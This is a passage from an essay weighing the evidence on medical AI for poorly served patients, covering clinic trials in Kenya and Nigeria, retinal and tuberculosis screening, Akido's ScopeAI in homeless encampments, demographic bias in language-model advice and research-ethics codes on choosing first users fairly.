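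The few patients who do benefit may benefit enormously, and their cases can easily be missed in an average over thousands of minor illnesses. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until the AI prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

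Clinicians also often do not fully follow good advice. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only about 20% of them fully and another 57% in part. In the earlier study, the AI issued several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen who later died, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

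A more troubling possibility is that AI improves the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading an AI's advice. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections.

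The health workers liked the AI and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the infections and anaemia cases that the workers detected. The AI's recommendations on tests and drugs were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of all the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

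The Nigerian result weakens the 2025 Penda findings, because Penda's raters also saw only the records. It is also a closer test of the assumption that AI helps most where skill is scarcest. The Nigerian workers train mainly in outreach and basic care, and in rural public clinics they may be the only provider a patient sees. If the assumption were true, they should have gained a lot.

One possible explanation is that the AI had only what the worker had typed, and a worker who doesn't know which questions matter will leave things out. When the researchers gave it the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctor's. Newer models are much stronger than those in these studies and may close more of the gap, but they still can't take account of a rash that nobody mentions.

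### Penda's patients are not the worst served

The trial compared a clinician who had AI with one who did not, so it is good evidence about adding AI to a working clinic. It provides no evidence about whether AI helps people who would otherwise get no care, which the better-than-nothing argument depends on.

Penda's patients have more alternatives than many other Kenyans do. They live in or near Nairobi, and insurance paid for over half of the visits in the first study. The clinics have laboratories and pharmacies, and they regularly audit their clinicians' work. The trial excluded patients whom researchers could not contact afterwards, which probably left out some of the poorest.

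Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool might do more good in places with lower standards, because Penda had less room to improve. That may be right, but nobody has tested it in a comparable trial. They also report that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Bad care kills many people who nominally have access to care, which is a reason not to dismiss help for existing clinics.

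Horizon 1000, the programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics, will operate in places less well equipped than Penda's clinics. Its $50 million in funding, technology and technical support averages $50,000 per clinic if it reaches all of them. OpenAI puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortage at about 5.6 million health workers, and says it will judge the programme by what improves care for patients and staff. That is the right standard, but if the benefit is as small as Penda's trial suggests, a study in a few dozen clinics would be unlikely to detect it.

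A more basic problem in Rwanda, where the programme starts, is that some health posts, the lowest level of medical facility, are not operating. In July 2026 members of parliament put the number at 128, according to allAfrica's *Health Posts to Offer More Services, Officials Say* (2026). Other posts were far from the communities they were meant to serve. The health ministry promised reforms to staffing and technology. Until a closed post reopens, it has no staff to use an AI adviser, and the people who live nearby have less care than anyone in the Penda studies.

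The time AI adds to a visit also matters more in a crowded clinic. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. At those speeds, a clinician sees 3.7 patients an hour instead of 4.6, and patients at the end of the queue may go home untreated. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so Penda may have solved this problem, but a clinic with slow internet might still have it.

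### Eye screening without a specialist

AI can do more for people without a specialist when it does a task that would otherwise require one. Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. But someone has to examine the retina first, and many clinics have nobody who can. Autonomous screening software analyzes a photograph of the retina to determine whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

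Google's early system for detecting diabetic retinopathy did well in the laboratory but ran into trouble in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed it in 11 clinics there for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses had been waiting up to ten weeks for specialists to assess their photographs, so immediate results could have helped a great deal. But the system rejected 21% of the images as too poor to read, often because they were taken in badly lit rooms. The clinics had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere, including people who were probably healthy and could hardly spare a day for travel. McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues (2025), in *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI*, also blame poor internet connections, gaps in staff training and patients' lack of trust. More careful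 preparation could have fixed most of these problems before they affected the first patients.

Later evidence from the United States is more encouraging. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared primary care sites run by Johns Hopkins Medicine between 2019 and 2021. The share of diabetic patients who had their yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the sites that adopted AI than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell slightly elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that an underserved group can gain more than average. The reason is that a patient who can have the test during an ordinary appointment doesn't need a second appointment, another day off work or a ride across town.

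The researchers did not assign AI to sites at random, so the sites that adopted it may have differed in other ways. The study also counted completed tests rather than treatments, and its patients already had a primary care clinic backed by an American health system.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could help scarce specialists in Bangladesh serve more patients. The trial randomly assigned 105 clinic days at an eye hospital to use AI or not. Patients whom the AI cleared could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. Among diabetic patients, the clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist per hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, a gain of 40%. Abràmoff founded the company that sells the software, and the trial did not measure patients'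 eyesight. But in a country with few eye doctors, 40% more patients per hour is a large gain if the quality of care does not fall.

### Tuberculosis screening

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is probably the strongest case for AI in places with no specialist. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* (Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled analysis of five African studies in which health workers searched for undiagnosed cases. The software detected 87% of people with tuberculosis and correctly cleared 74% of those without it.

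Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease. The software would find about 9 of them and raise a false alarm for about 257 of the other 990, so only about one flagged person in 30 would be ill. The flagged people would then take a more accurate laboratory test, so the laboratory would test about 266 people instead of 1,000. A district that can afford 300 tests could find nearly all its cases this way, while one that can afford 50 would find far fewer.

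The estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of healthy people correctly cleared ran from 55% to 93%, or about 70 to 450 false alarms in this example. All five studies had a high risk of bias, and none reported whether patients lived longer or recovered more often. The analysis also could not assess accuracy separately for people with HIV, who are especially likely to develop tuberculosis.

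The World Health Organization nevertheless said in its 2021 screening guideline that software may replace human readers of these X-rays for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional, meaning that the WHO judged the benefits to probably outweigh the harms, though perhaps not everywhere. It also rated the certainty of the evidence as low, so better studies could change the estimates. The recommendation seems reasonable where the X-ray would otherwise go unread, but it is weaker support than people sometimes assume when they hear that the WHO recommends the technology.

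### Skill on a test and benefit to a patient

AI has done far better on tests of medical skill than in clinics. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

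The physicians in the newer study could use reference materials, which answers an objection to an earlier version. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that the AI scored up to 85%, compared with 19.9% for experienced physicians. But those physicians had worked without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. The AI still did much better when physicians had more help, so it is clearly better than a generalist on this kind of task.

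However, a simulated case leaves out most of what makes care difficult in a poor clinic. Every question gets a usable answer and every test comes back with a result. In a real clinic, the patient may speak another language or leave before the blood test, or the clinic may have no blood test. Cases in the New England Journal of Medicine also tend to involve unusual diseases, which may need treatment that a rural clinic can't provide. Most patients at a rural clinic have common illnesses, for which the AI's advantage over a competent clinician is likely to be smaller.

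The Microsoft study therefore shows what AI can do once other people have done their work. The Penda trial measured how much an older model helped patients in clinics where staff could ignore its advice and most patients would have recovered anyway. The two results are compatible, but a company that cites the Microsoft study as proof that poor patients will benefit leaves out most of the steps between an AI's ability and a patient's health.

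### The argument from missing medicines and staff

McCoy and colleagues think these missing steps decide the matter. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI advice helps a patient only if somebody can act on it.
2. Many poorly served places lack the staff, medicines, equipment or electricity to do so.
3. Money and attention spent on AI there could have gone to those basic needs.

They conclude that AI can't work well or ethically in such places until the basics are in place. Their example is an AI that perfectly predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Even with a correct prediction, the patient dies if there are no antibiotics, fluids or monitors. They add that more than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity.

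An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the claim that the worst served gain most. Suppose a patient benefits only if the diagnosis is correct and four other things happen: the patient reaches the clinic, the staff follow the advice, the drug is in stock and the patient takes it. In a decent clinic, each of the four happens 80% of the time, and AI raises correct diagnoses from 70% to 90%. In a badly supplied clinic, each happens 50% of the time, and AI raises correct diagnoses from 30% to 90%.

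| | Helped without AI, per 100 patients | Helped with AI, per 100 patients | Extra patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decent clinic | 29 | 37 | 8 |
| Badly supplied clinic | 2 | 6 | 4 |

In this example, the worst served gain the most only in proportion. AI triples the number of patients the second clinic helps, but it adds twice as many at the first. Better supplies would do more than AI for the second clinic. If its other four steps worked as well as the first clinic's, it would help 12 patients per 100 without AI and 37 with it.

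Something similar happened in Rwanda with a much simpler technology. Abdi and colleagues cite a study of RapidSMS, a text-message system for community health workers, which used data from 461 health centres between 2012 and 2016. Mothers and children used health services more only where the centres received other support as well as RapidSMS, which was ineffective on its own.

Wayan Vota, co-founder of ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, takes almost the opposite view. In *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, Vota (2025) makes the better-than-nothing argument for poor countries, saying that ordinary training will never give them enough doctors. He thinks withholding AI will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. He does not want AI to replace health workers, and he asks for local adaptation and human oversight.

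His argument relies on Microsoft's 2025 result, which measured skill on a test. He also says that deployment becomes an ethical duty where AI "demonstrably outperforms available alternatives". By that standard, the duty doesn't yet apply to AI advice in African primary care, because neither Penda nor the Nigerian researchers have shown that it improves patient outcomes. The duty comes closer to applying to X-ray screening in a district that has no radiologist but has enough drugs.

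Oversight creates another difficulty for his position. Chris Zielinski asked in a comment on the article what the staffing benefit is if a physician must be present whenever anyone uses AI. The Bangladesh trial saved time by letting AI finish some visits without the specialist. AI Consult checks clinicians' work, which may make them better but does not increase their number.

AI doesn't always compete with basic supplies, though McCoy and colleagues treat the two as competing in every case. At Penda, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient in the AI group, more than the 4 cents the model cost, so the tool may have left more money for other things. Some AI also helps decide who should get a scarce drug or the only seat in an ambulance, which matters most when there isn't enough for everyone.

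But Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had years of practice at checking its clinicians' work before it added AI. A clinic starting without these would have to pay for them too, and the comparison with refrigerators and medicines would then need to be taken seriously. Bishop reports that the Gates Foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI for health workers, farmers and teachers. The share that goes to the records, training and power supply that support the AI may matter more than the choice of model.

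### The evidence is thinnest where the hopes are highest

Few researchers work where people expect AI to do the most good. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026) describes a survey of 6,362 research papers on AI in eye care. China produced 28.7% of them and the United States 19.3%, while many countries with a lot of blindness and few eye doctors produced very few. The researchers call this a warning signal and do not claim that AI has widened inequality, since a count of papers doesn't show where clinics use AI or how well it works. China and India also show that a country can build its own research by investing in it.

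Abdi and colleagues found that the evidence from across Africa gets weaker as the technology gets more advanced. The most consistent results came from text messages. In 12 randomized trials, text reminders roughly doubled the odds that people kept their appointments. Most AI studies tested accuracy or described how developers built a system, and very few followed patients. The search ended in May 2025, so it missed the Penda trial, which improves considerably on this evidence but took place in one private network in and around one capital city.

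This gap exists partly for practical reasons. Researchers at Penda could use electronic records, and they had patients with telephones and staff to call them back. A district without these is harder to study, and its patients are harder to treat for the same reasons. The evidence therefore tends to come from the better-off parts of the poor world, and people then apply it to the rest.

Horizon 1000 could fill much of the gap in evidence, because it will take years to reach 1,000 clinics and some will have to wait anyway. If a lottery decided the order, researchers could compare deaths and recoveries in clinics that have AI with those in clinics still waiting, and so measure what AI adds in places much poorer than Penda. This would still leave out people near a closed health post. Testing whether AI is better than nothing for them would mean offering it where there is no clinic and comparing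 the results with similar places that have neither AI nor a clinic.

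## Vulnerability and the fair choice of first users

Anyone who tests an AI service in a district without a clinic has to choose some of the worst-off people to use it first. Goodridge and Blackstock think the vulnerability of homeless and low-income patients is a reason not to choose them. But vulnerable people may also lose the most by waiting, which can be a reason to choose them. Which reason is stronger depends largely on what makes a person vulnerable to an AI's mistakes.

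### Labels and layers

In research ethics, people are vulnerable if they are more likely than others to be harmed or wronged, or less able to protect their own interests. Regulators have mostly handled this by listing vulnerable groups. The US rules, which date from 1981, have special sections on fetuses, minors and prisoners, according to *Reviewing fair subject selection considerations*. The rules also mention people with impaired decision-making capacity and "economically or educationally disadvantaged persons", which would cover nearly every homeless patient.

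An ethics committee can easily apply a list of vulnerable groups, but the list reveals little about what could go wrong. A software engineer who spends a summer living in her van, with a phone and good insurance, may count as homeless. A farmer with a paid-off house, no mobile signal and no doctor within an hour's drive isn't on any list, though an AI's mistake could do him more damage.

The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that ethicists think of vulnerability as layers instead of labels. On her account, a woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but she has a layer of vulnerability if she lives in a country that denies reproductive rights, and another if she is also poor. A layer depends on the person's situation, so changing the situation can remove it.

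Critics of broad definitions worry that if vulnerability depends on circumstances, almost everyone is vulnerable to something and the word stops guiding anybody. This is a fair worry about the word in general, but it matters less once the risk is specific. For an AI's errors, four abilities matter most:

1. Noticing the error. A patient who has taken the same pills for years may see that the new ones are wrong. Someone who last saw a doctor ten years ago has nothing to compare the advice with.
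2. Surviving the error. A week on the wrong drug is unpleasant for a person with a warm bed, but it could put someone with untreated diabetes and a tent into hospital.
3. Reaching someone who can correct it. This usually takes a charged phone, a bus fare and a clinic that will see you.
4. Complaining. A complaint may come too late for the patient who makes it, but it tells the developer that something is wrong.

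### How one error rate does unequal harm

Suppose an AI makes 20 serious errors per 1,000 patients, whoever the patients are. An error does no harm if somebody notices it and the patient then reaches a person who corrects it in time. Of the errors that nobody corrects, some share causes serious harm. If *n* is the chance that somebody notices, *r* the chance of then reaching help, and *s* the share of uncorrected errors that cause serious harm, then

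serious harms per 1,000 patients = 20 × (1 − *nr*) × *s*.

With invented but plausible values, the result differs a lot between groups:

| | Patients with a home and a doctor | Homeless patients | Homeless patients whom a worker revisits after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices (*n*) | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| The patient then reaches help (*r*) | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 10.4 | 18 | 3.8 |
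| Share causing serious harm (*s*) | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Serious harms per 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

The same AI does about five times as much harm to the homeless patients as to the others. The developer would have to remove four fifths of the errors to close this gap through accuracy alone, but a return visit after three days closes nearly all of it without any change to the AI. Looking at the layers of their vulnerability therefore suggests paying for return visits, rather than keeping the AI away from homeless people because they are labelled vulnerable.

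A fault lasts longer when the people it harms are less able to complain. If a developer investigates after three complaints, and half of the people harmed complain, the fault will harm about six people first. If one in 20 complains, it will harm about 60. So a low number of complaints from an encampment is poor evidence that the service is safe there.

### ScopeAI in the encampments

Akido's outreach workers use a system called ScopeAI to question homeless patients before a remote doctor approves the treatment. The software runs on the worker's tablet, listens to the conversation and bases each new question on the patient's answers. In a demonstration described by LAist, which used an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing, ScopeAI suggested chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or chronic bronchitis as possible diagnoses, along with a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler.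 The doctor can arrange to see the patient if the case is complex.

Akido's street teams began using the system in Los Angeles County in 2023. Karthik Murali, who runs the company's programmes for poorly served patients, says each street doctor used to carry about 200 homeless patients and now carries about 350. He attributes the increase to doctors spending less time on routine questions and paperwork. Each patient now has, on average, 43% less of a doctor's time. Patients lose nothing if all of that time went on routine questions and paperwork, but doctors may have spent some of it noticing things about their patients.

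Akido also says that the correct diagnosis is among ScopeAI's top three suggestions 99% of the time. If that rate holds in encampments, the list would omit the correct diagnosis for only about 50 of the first 5,000 patients. A buyer would want to know who decided which diagnosis was correct, and how many of the patients behind the 99% figure were homeless. The doctor can change or reject the suggestions, but usually has to judge them without examining the patient.

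Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, raises a concern that even a perfect score would not address. He recently treated a homeless man with scabies, a skin infestation of mites. Feldman would normally prescribe a shampoo or body wash, but the man had nowhere to shower, so he prescribed pills instead. The man needed one dose immediately and another a week later. Feldman could give him both and hope that nobody stole the second, send him to a pharmacy, or try to find him again in a week. The diagnosis was easy, but it was difficult to find a treatment that would work for a man in his situation, and Akido's 99% score does not measure that part of care.

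Feldman told reporters that an AI could not make such a calculation. This is probably too strong, because a current model could weigh the same options if it were told that the man had no shower and was likely to lose his pills. His better point is that the AI might not ask about these things, and that a doctor who has never seen where the patient lives might not think to ask either. Akido could add a question about washing to every visit, but it would also need questions about refrigerators, dogs, shelter curfews and whatever else turns out to matter. Feldman also said that a homeless patient who has trouble with a drug often has no easy way to contact the doctor, which is the third ability listed above.

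The obvious reply is that most homeless people don't have Feldman. Steve Good, whose organisation Five Keys runs shelters in San Francisco and works with Akido, says some of them haven't seen a doctor for years. This reply is strong for opioid addiction. Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* reports that eight in ten of the people Akido cares for on the street have a substance use disorder, and that its teams can start medication for opioid addiction within four hours of first meeting someone. Getting an ordinary appointment may take days or weeks. These drugs substantially reduce deaths, so prompt treatment could make up for quite a few errors elsewhere.

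But the reply does not cover everyone on the doctor's list. Suppose that in a year, 8% of homeless people without a doctor suffer serious harm that good care would have prevented, compared with 4% of those in a street doctor's care. Before the AI, the doctor has 200 patients and another 150 people have no doctor, which gives 8 + 12 = 20 serious harms. Suppose the AI lets the doctor take on all 350, but care gets slightly worse, so that 5% suffer serious harm. The total falls to 17.5. Harms among the 150 new patients fall from 12 to 7.5, but harms among the 200 existing patients rise from 8 to 10, because for them the AI replaced something better. If the rate rose to 6%, the total would be 21 and the AI would have done more harm than good.

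Akido's own results are encouraging but don't show which of these has happened. The company told Fierce Healthcare that emergency department visits had fallen by 40% in some areas. By July 2026 it was claiming a 55% reduction in visits among people in the Los Angeles encampments, according to *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026). People often join a medical programme when they are at their sickest, so their emergency visits would usually fall somewhat afterwards anyway. A comparison with similar people who had a street doctor but no AI would be far more informative. The company also reports that 70% of patients are still in the programme after six months. That is impressive for people who move often and distrust hospitals, but the other 30% may never have a return visit.

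### When the word "unhoused" changes the advice

The worked example assumed that the AI makes errors equally often for everyone. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 casts doubt on this. Researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same medical details. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, and that the patient's background sometimes changed them. The models suggested advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

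The models were more likely to send patients labelled as Black or unhoused for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, even when nothing in the case called for it, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, found that GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was unhoused. Differences in how urgently the models recommended seeing a patient were mostly small, at around 3% in the two models that showed any clear effect.

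An unnecessary mental health assessment could harm patients, because a clinician who suspects a psychiatric problem may look less hard for a heart problem. The assessment could also drive away patients who already feel that doctors don't believe them. Jessica Nowlan, whose organisation Reimagine Freedom is bringing ScopeAI to centres for women who have been in jail or prison, told LAist that many of these women had seen their medical concerns ignored.

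However, the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, ran a similar test with 12 models and 100 cases of dizziness. Labeling a patient as homeless made a mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less likely. The differences shrank when the case description included clearer diagnostic information. So the label may matter most when the model has little other information, as often happens on the street, where a patient may have no records.

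Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found GPT-5 no better than GPT-4o, and apparently worse on several measures. But *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026), which tested models on dental X-rays, found that a patient's race changed the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about half a point or less on a 100-point scale. This fits Tessler and colleagues' finding about clear information, since an X-ray leaves less to guess than a complaint of dizziness. None of these studies tested ScopeAI.

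In the 2025 study, extra instructions reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. But telling the models to ignore who the patient is would not address Feldman's complaint that an AI might pay too little attention to homelessness. The study and Feldman are both right, because housing is relevant to some medical decisions but not others. A man without a shower should get a different scabies prescription, but his lack of an address should not affect whether he gets a scan for chest pain. A developer therefore has to check the decisions one by one, with people who know life in an encampment.

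Removing the bias would also not make the harm equal. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 invented cases under 16 conditions. Race, sex and barriers to care made no significant difference, though the test was too small to rule out an important one. The tool also underrated 52% of the emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who follows that advice may get an appointment the next morning if she has a good doctor, but if she has no doctor, she may collapse before she finds one.

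### What the research codes say about choosing people

Research ethicists have argued for half a century about who should go first. Their codes don't strictly bind a company that offers AI as ordinary care, but these ethicists have thought about the choice for longer than people in any other field.

The commission behind the Belmont Report worried most that researchers might repeatedly choose racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people in institutions because they are readily available, as *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts. It said researchers should choose people for reasons connected with the problem under study. It also proposed an order of preference among groups, such as adults before children, and thought that some groups, such as prisoners, should take part only under certain conditions, if at all. When research carries risks and offers no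 treatment, the commission wanted researchers to recruit less burdened people first, unless the research concerns a condition specific to the burdened group.

Akido may not have chosen homeless patients for convenience. They are hard to find and treat, and Matthew Siegler, one of its executives, says that many companies have the technology but "don't want to deploy it for this population", according to Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S* (2026). The shortage of street doctors also gives Akido a reason to start with them other than convenience. But patients who rarely complain and can't go elsewhere are convenient in another way, because a company can make mistakes in treating them with few consequences. A useful test is whether a company would still start with these patients if they could complain as loudly as insured ones.

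In a passage closer to the present case, the Belmont Report calls it unfair for people who depend on public health care to become the preferred pool of research subjects if better-off people are likely to get the benefits. Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people with low incomes, pays for Akido's street medicine. Akido is now expanding ScopeAI across 100 clinics with access to a million people. The expansion would be unfair if Akido improved the service by treating people in encampments and then offered the improved version only to clinic patients, but the company is also expanding its street programmes.

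More recent codes give more weight to the harm of leaving people out. In October 2024, the World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international code for medical research. The declaration now says that vulnerability can depend on context and change over time, which is close to Luna's view. It also says that excluding vulnerable groups with distinctive health needs from research can perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage, so researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. Research with particularly vulnerable people must respond to their needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the research cannot be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would worsen their disadvantage.

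The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) took a similar view in its 2016 guidelines. It ruled out choosing people because their social or economic position makes them easy to recruit or manipulate. But it also required a justification for excluding groups in need of special protection, and called for under-represented groups to have appropriate access to research. The guidelines don't settle who counts as under-represented. Żuradzki and Malinowska (2024) point out in *Ethno-racial categorisations for biomedical studies* that the guidelines list only children, women and pregnant women.

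Under the Helsinki rule, much of ScopeAI's testing could take place outside homeless encampments. Testers can check in an ordinary clinic whether the system recognises chronic bronchitis, for example. But they need an encampment to check whether it asks about showers, and homeless patients would be worse off if nobody checked this.

### Four demands that pull apart

"Choose first users fairly" turns out to contain several demands. MacKay and Saylor, in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection*, separate four of them:

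1. Fair inclusion. Studies must include enough kinds of people for the knowledge to benefit society fairly. An AI that developers tested only on people with addresses may fail people without them.
2. Fair burden sharing. If taking part is likely to cost participants more than they gain, the burden should fall on those best able to bear it, and nobody should face an unacceptably high risk.
3. Fair opportunity. If taking part is likely to benefit participants on balance, people should have a fair chance to join.
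4. Fair distribution of third-party risks. The choice of participants also affects bystanders. Scabies is contagious, so a bad prescription for one man puts everyone in his shelter at risk.

Fair inclusion, fair burden sharing and fair opportunity often conflict. MacKay and Saylor give the example of research on heart disease among low-income African Americans who have several other illnesses. Fair inclusion requires studying them, because treatments may work differently for them. Fair burden sharing is a reason not to, because they already bear more than their share of burdens. Fair inclusion can also conflict with fair opportunity, since reserving places for an under-represented group means turning away other volunteers who might have benefited.

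Burden sharing and opportunity do not conflict in principle. Burden sharing applies when a person can expect to lose by taking part, and opportunity when she can expect to gain, and the same person can't be in both positions. This explains a good deal of the dispute over early AI. Gates expects patients to gain and therefore demands an opportunity for them. Goodridge and Blackstock expect them to carry risks for other people's benefit, so they object to the burden. The two sides could agree on every moral principle and still disagree about early AI, because they expect the AI to do different things.

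MacKay and Saylor add that a study may be a good bet for one participant and a bad one for another, for example because they have different alternatives. In the worked example, ScopeAI was a good bet for the 150 people with no doctor and a bad one for the 200 who already had one. A company would miss this difference if it treated "the homeless" as one group. Fair opportunity would mean letting the 150 in, and fair burden sharing would mean letting the 200 keep the service they had, at least until the AI had been shown to work well.

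Żuradzki (2020), in *The Fifth Face of Fair Subject Selection*, replied that the four demands leave open a fifth issue, which is how researchers group people. He and Malinowska later argued that researchers who want to divide people by race should say in advance what mechanism might connect race with the treatment's effects. For homelessness the mechanisms are obvious, since not having a shower, a refrigerator or a phone affects treatment. But these are specific layers of vulnerability that a study could record directly, and not every homeless person has all of them. For example, someone who sleeps in a van but showers at a gym can use the body wash.

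When the demands conflict, MacKay and Saylor usually favour inclusion. They borrow a test from the ethics of discrimination. Under this test, researchers may treat some people unfairly only if doing so significantly advances an important purpose, no fairer method would work without unduly burdening the researchers, and the purpose outweighs both the interests it frustrates and the wrong itself. They consider knowledge that benefits everyone fairly to be perhaps the most important purpose of research. Their argument seems right when the alternative is permanent ignorance about a group. It is a weaker defence of a launch in which the first users carry the burden and nobody learns from it.

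In *Fair subject selection in clinical research*, MacKay (2016) rejected the common view that researchers should exclude people who are more susceptible to risk. He argued for formal equality of opportunity, which forbids excluding people for illegitimate reasons. The difficulty with this position is that if an AI's errors harm homeless patients five times as much, as in the numbers above, their susceptibility is a real reason for caution. But the return visit removes most of the difference, and a developer that has decided not to pay for return visits can't fairly cite the remaining risk to exclude these patients.

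### When protection wrongs people

People have sometimes fought the rules meant to protect them. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists, many from the group ACT UP, protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By then the agency had approved only one drug against HIV, AZT, and people were dying while other drugs were still in trials. The activists argued that for someone with a fatal disease and no other treatment, a trial is a form of health care. Many trials also enrolled few women or people who injected drugs, so these patients had little chance of getting experimental treatment. In 1989 the government began letting people who couldn't join a trial get certain unapproved drugs while the trials continued.

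One of those drugs, ddI, caused inflammation of the pancreas, which killed some of the people who took it. Early access was dangerous, as the regulators had feared. But many patients would have died waiting for certainty, and ddI later won approval. The activists were right that the danger of a drug has to be compared with the danger of going without it.

This supports Gates more than it supports Akido. The activists had studied the drugs and asked for them, and they demanded and won a say in how researchers designed the trials. Nobody in the encampments campaigned for ScopeAI. The example shows that it can be wrong to refuse vulnerable people who want to take a risk, but not that a company may decide for them that the risk is worth taking. Akido has set up an advisory council that includes patient advocates. This is a step towards what the activists had, but how much it matters will depend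 on whether the council can stop anything.

Excluding women from trials was a less obvious wrong. In 1977, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. The advice included women who used contraception or did not intend to have children. The agency withdrew it in 1993. That year Congress also required trials funded by the National Institutes of Health to include enough women and members of minorities to show whether a treatment affects them differently.

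Clinical trials still largely exclude pregnant women. The main trials of the first Covid-19 vaccines did so, and at the end of 2020 pregnant nurses had to decide whether to be vaccinated with almost no data on vaccination during pregnancy. The exclusion moved the risk of being first from a trial, where researchers would have watched these women closely, into ordinary life.

Suppose an AI system has a fault that harms one in 100 homeless patients and nobody else. A supervised trial with 300 of them would harm about three and would probably reveal the fault. If the developer leaves homeless patients out of the trial, and a county later assumes the system is proven and uses it for 10,000 homeless people, it would harm about 100. Few would complain, so it might take a long time for anyone to find the cause.

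### Starting where AI works best

If vulnerable people shouldn't bear the first errors, the natural alternative is to launch AI where it works best and bring in everyone else later. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend a version of this in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (2024). A developer whose AI works badly for an under-represented group can delay it for everyone, release it to everyone, or release it only to the groups for whom it works. They think the last option, selective deployment, is sometimes right, even when the excluded group has suffered historic injustice.

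Their easier case is breast cancer. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a tool that predicts how women with the disease will do on different treatments, using data from almost a million women. For every 100 women with breast cancer there is about one man, and the disease differs between the sexes, so the researchers left men out. Delaying the tool's release would have kept it from many women who could use it, without helping any man. Releasing it for men could have led to bad treatment decisions.

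The harder case is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Google's app DermAssist identifies skin conditions from photographs. Google's scientists trained an early version on 16,530 samples, of which only 46 came from people with the darkest skin type. They validated it on 4,146 samples, of which only one did. Vandersluis and Savulescu ask what would be right if the app harmed dark-skinned people. They don't claim that it does, because nobody has published the evidence.

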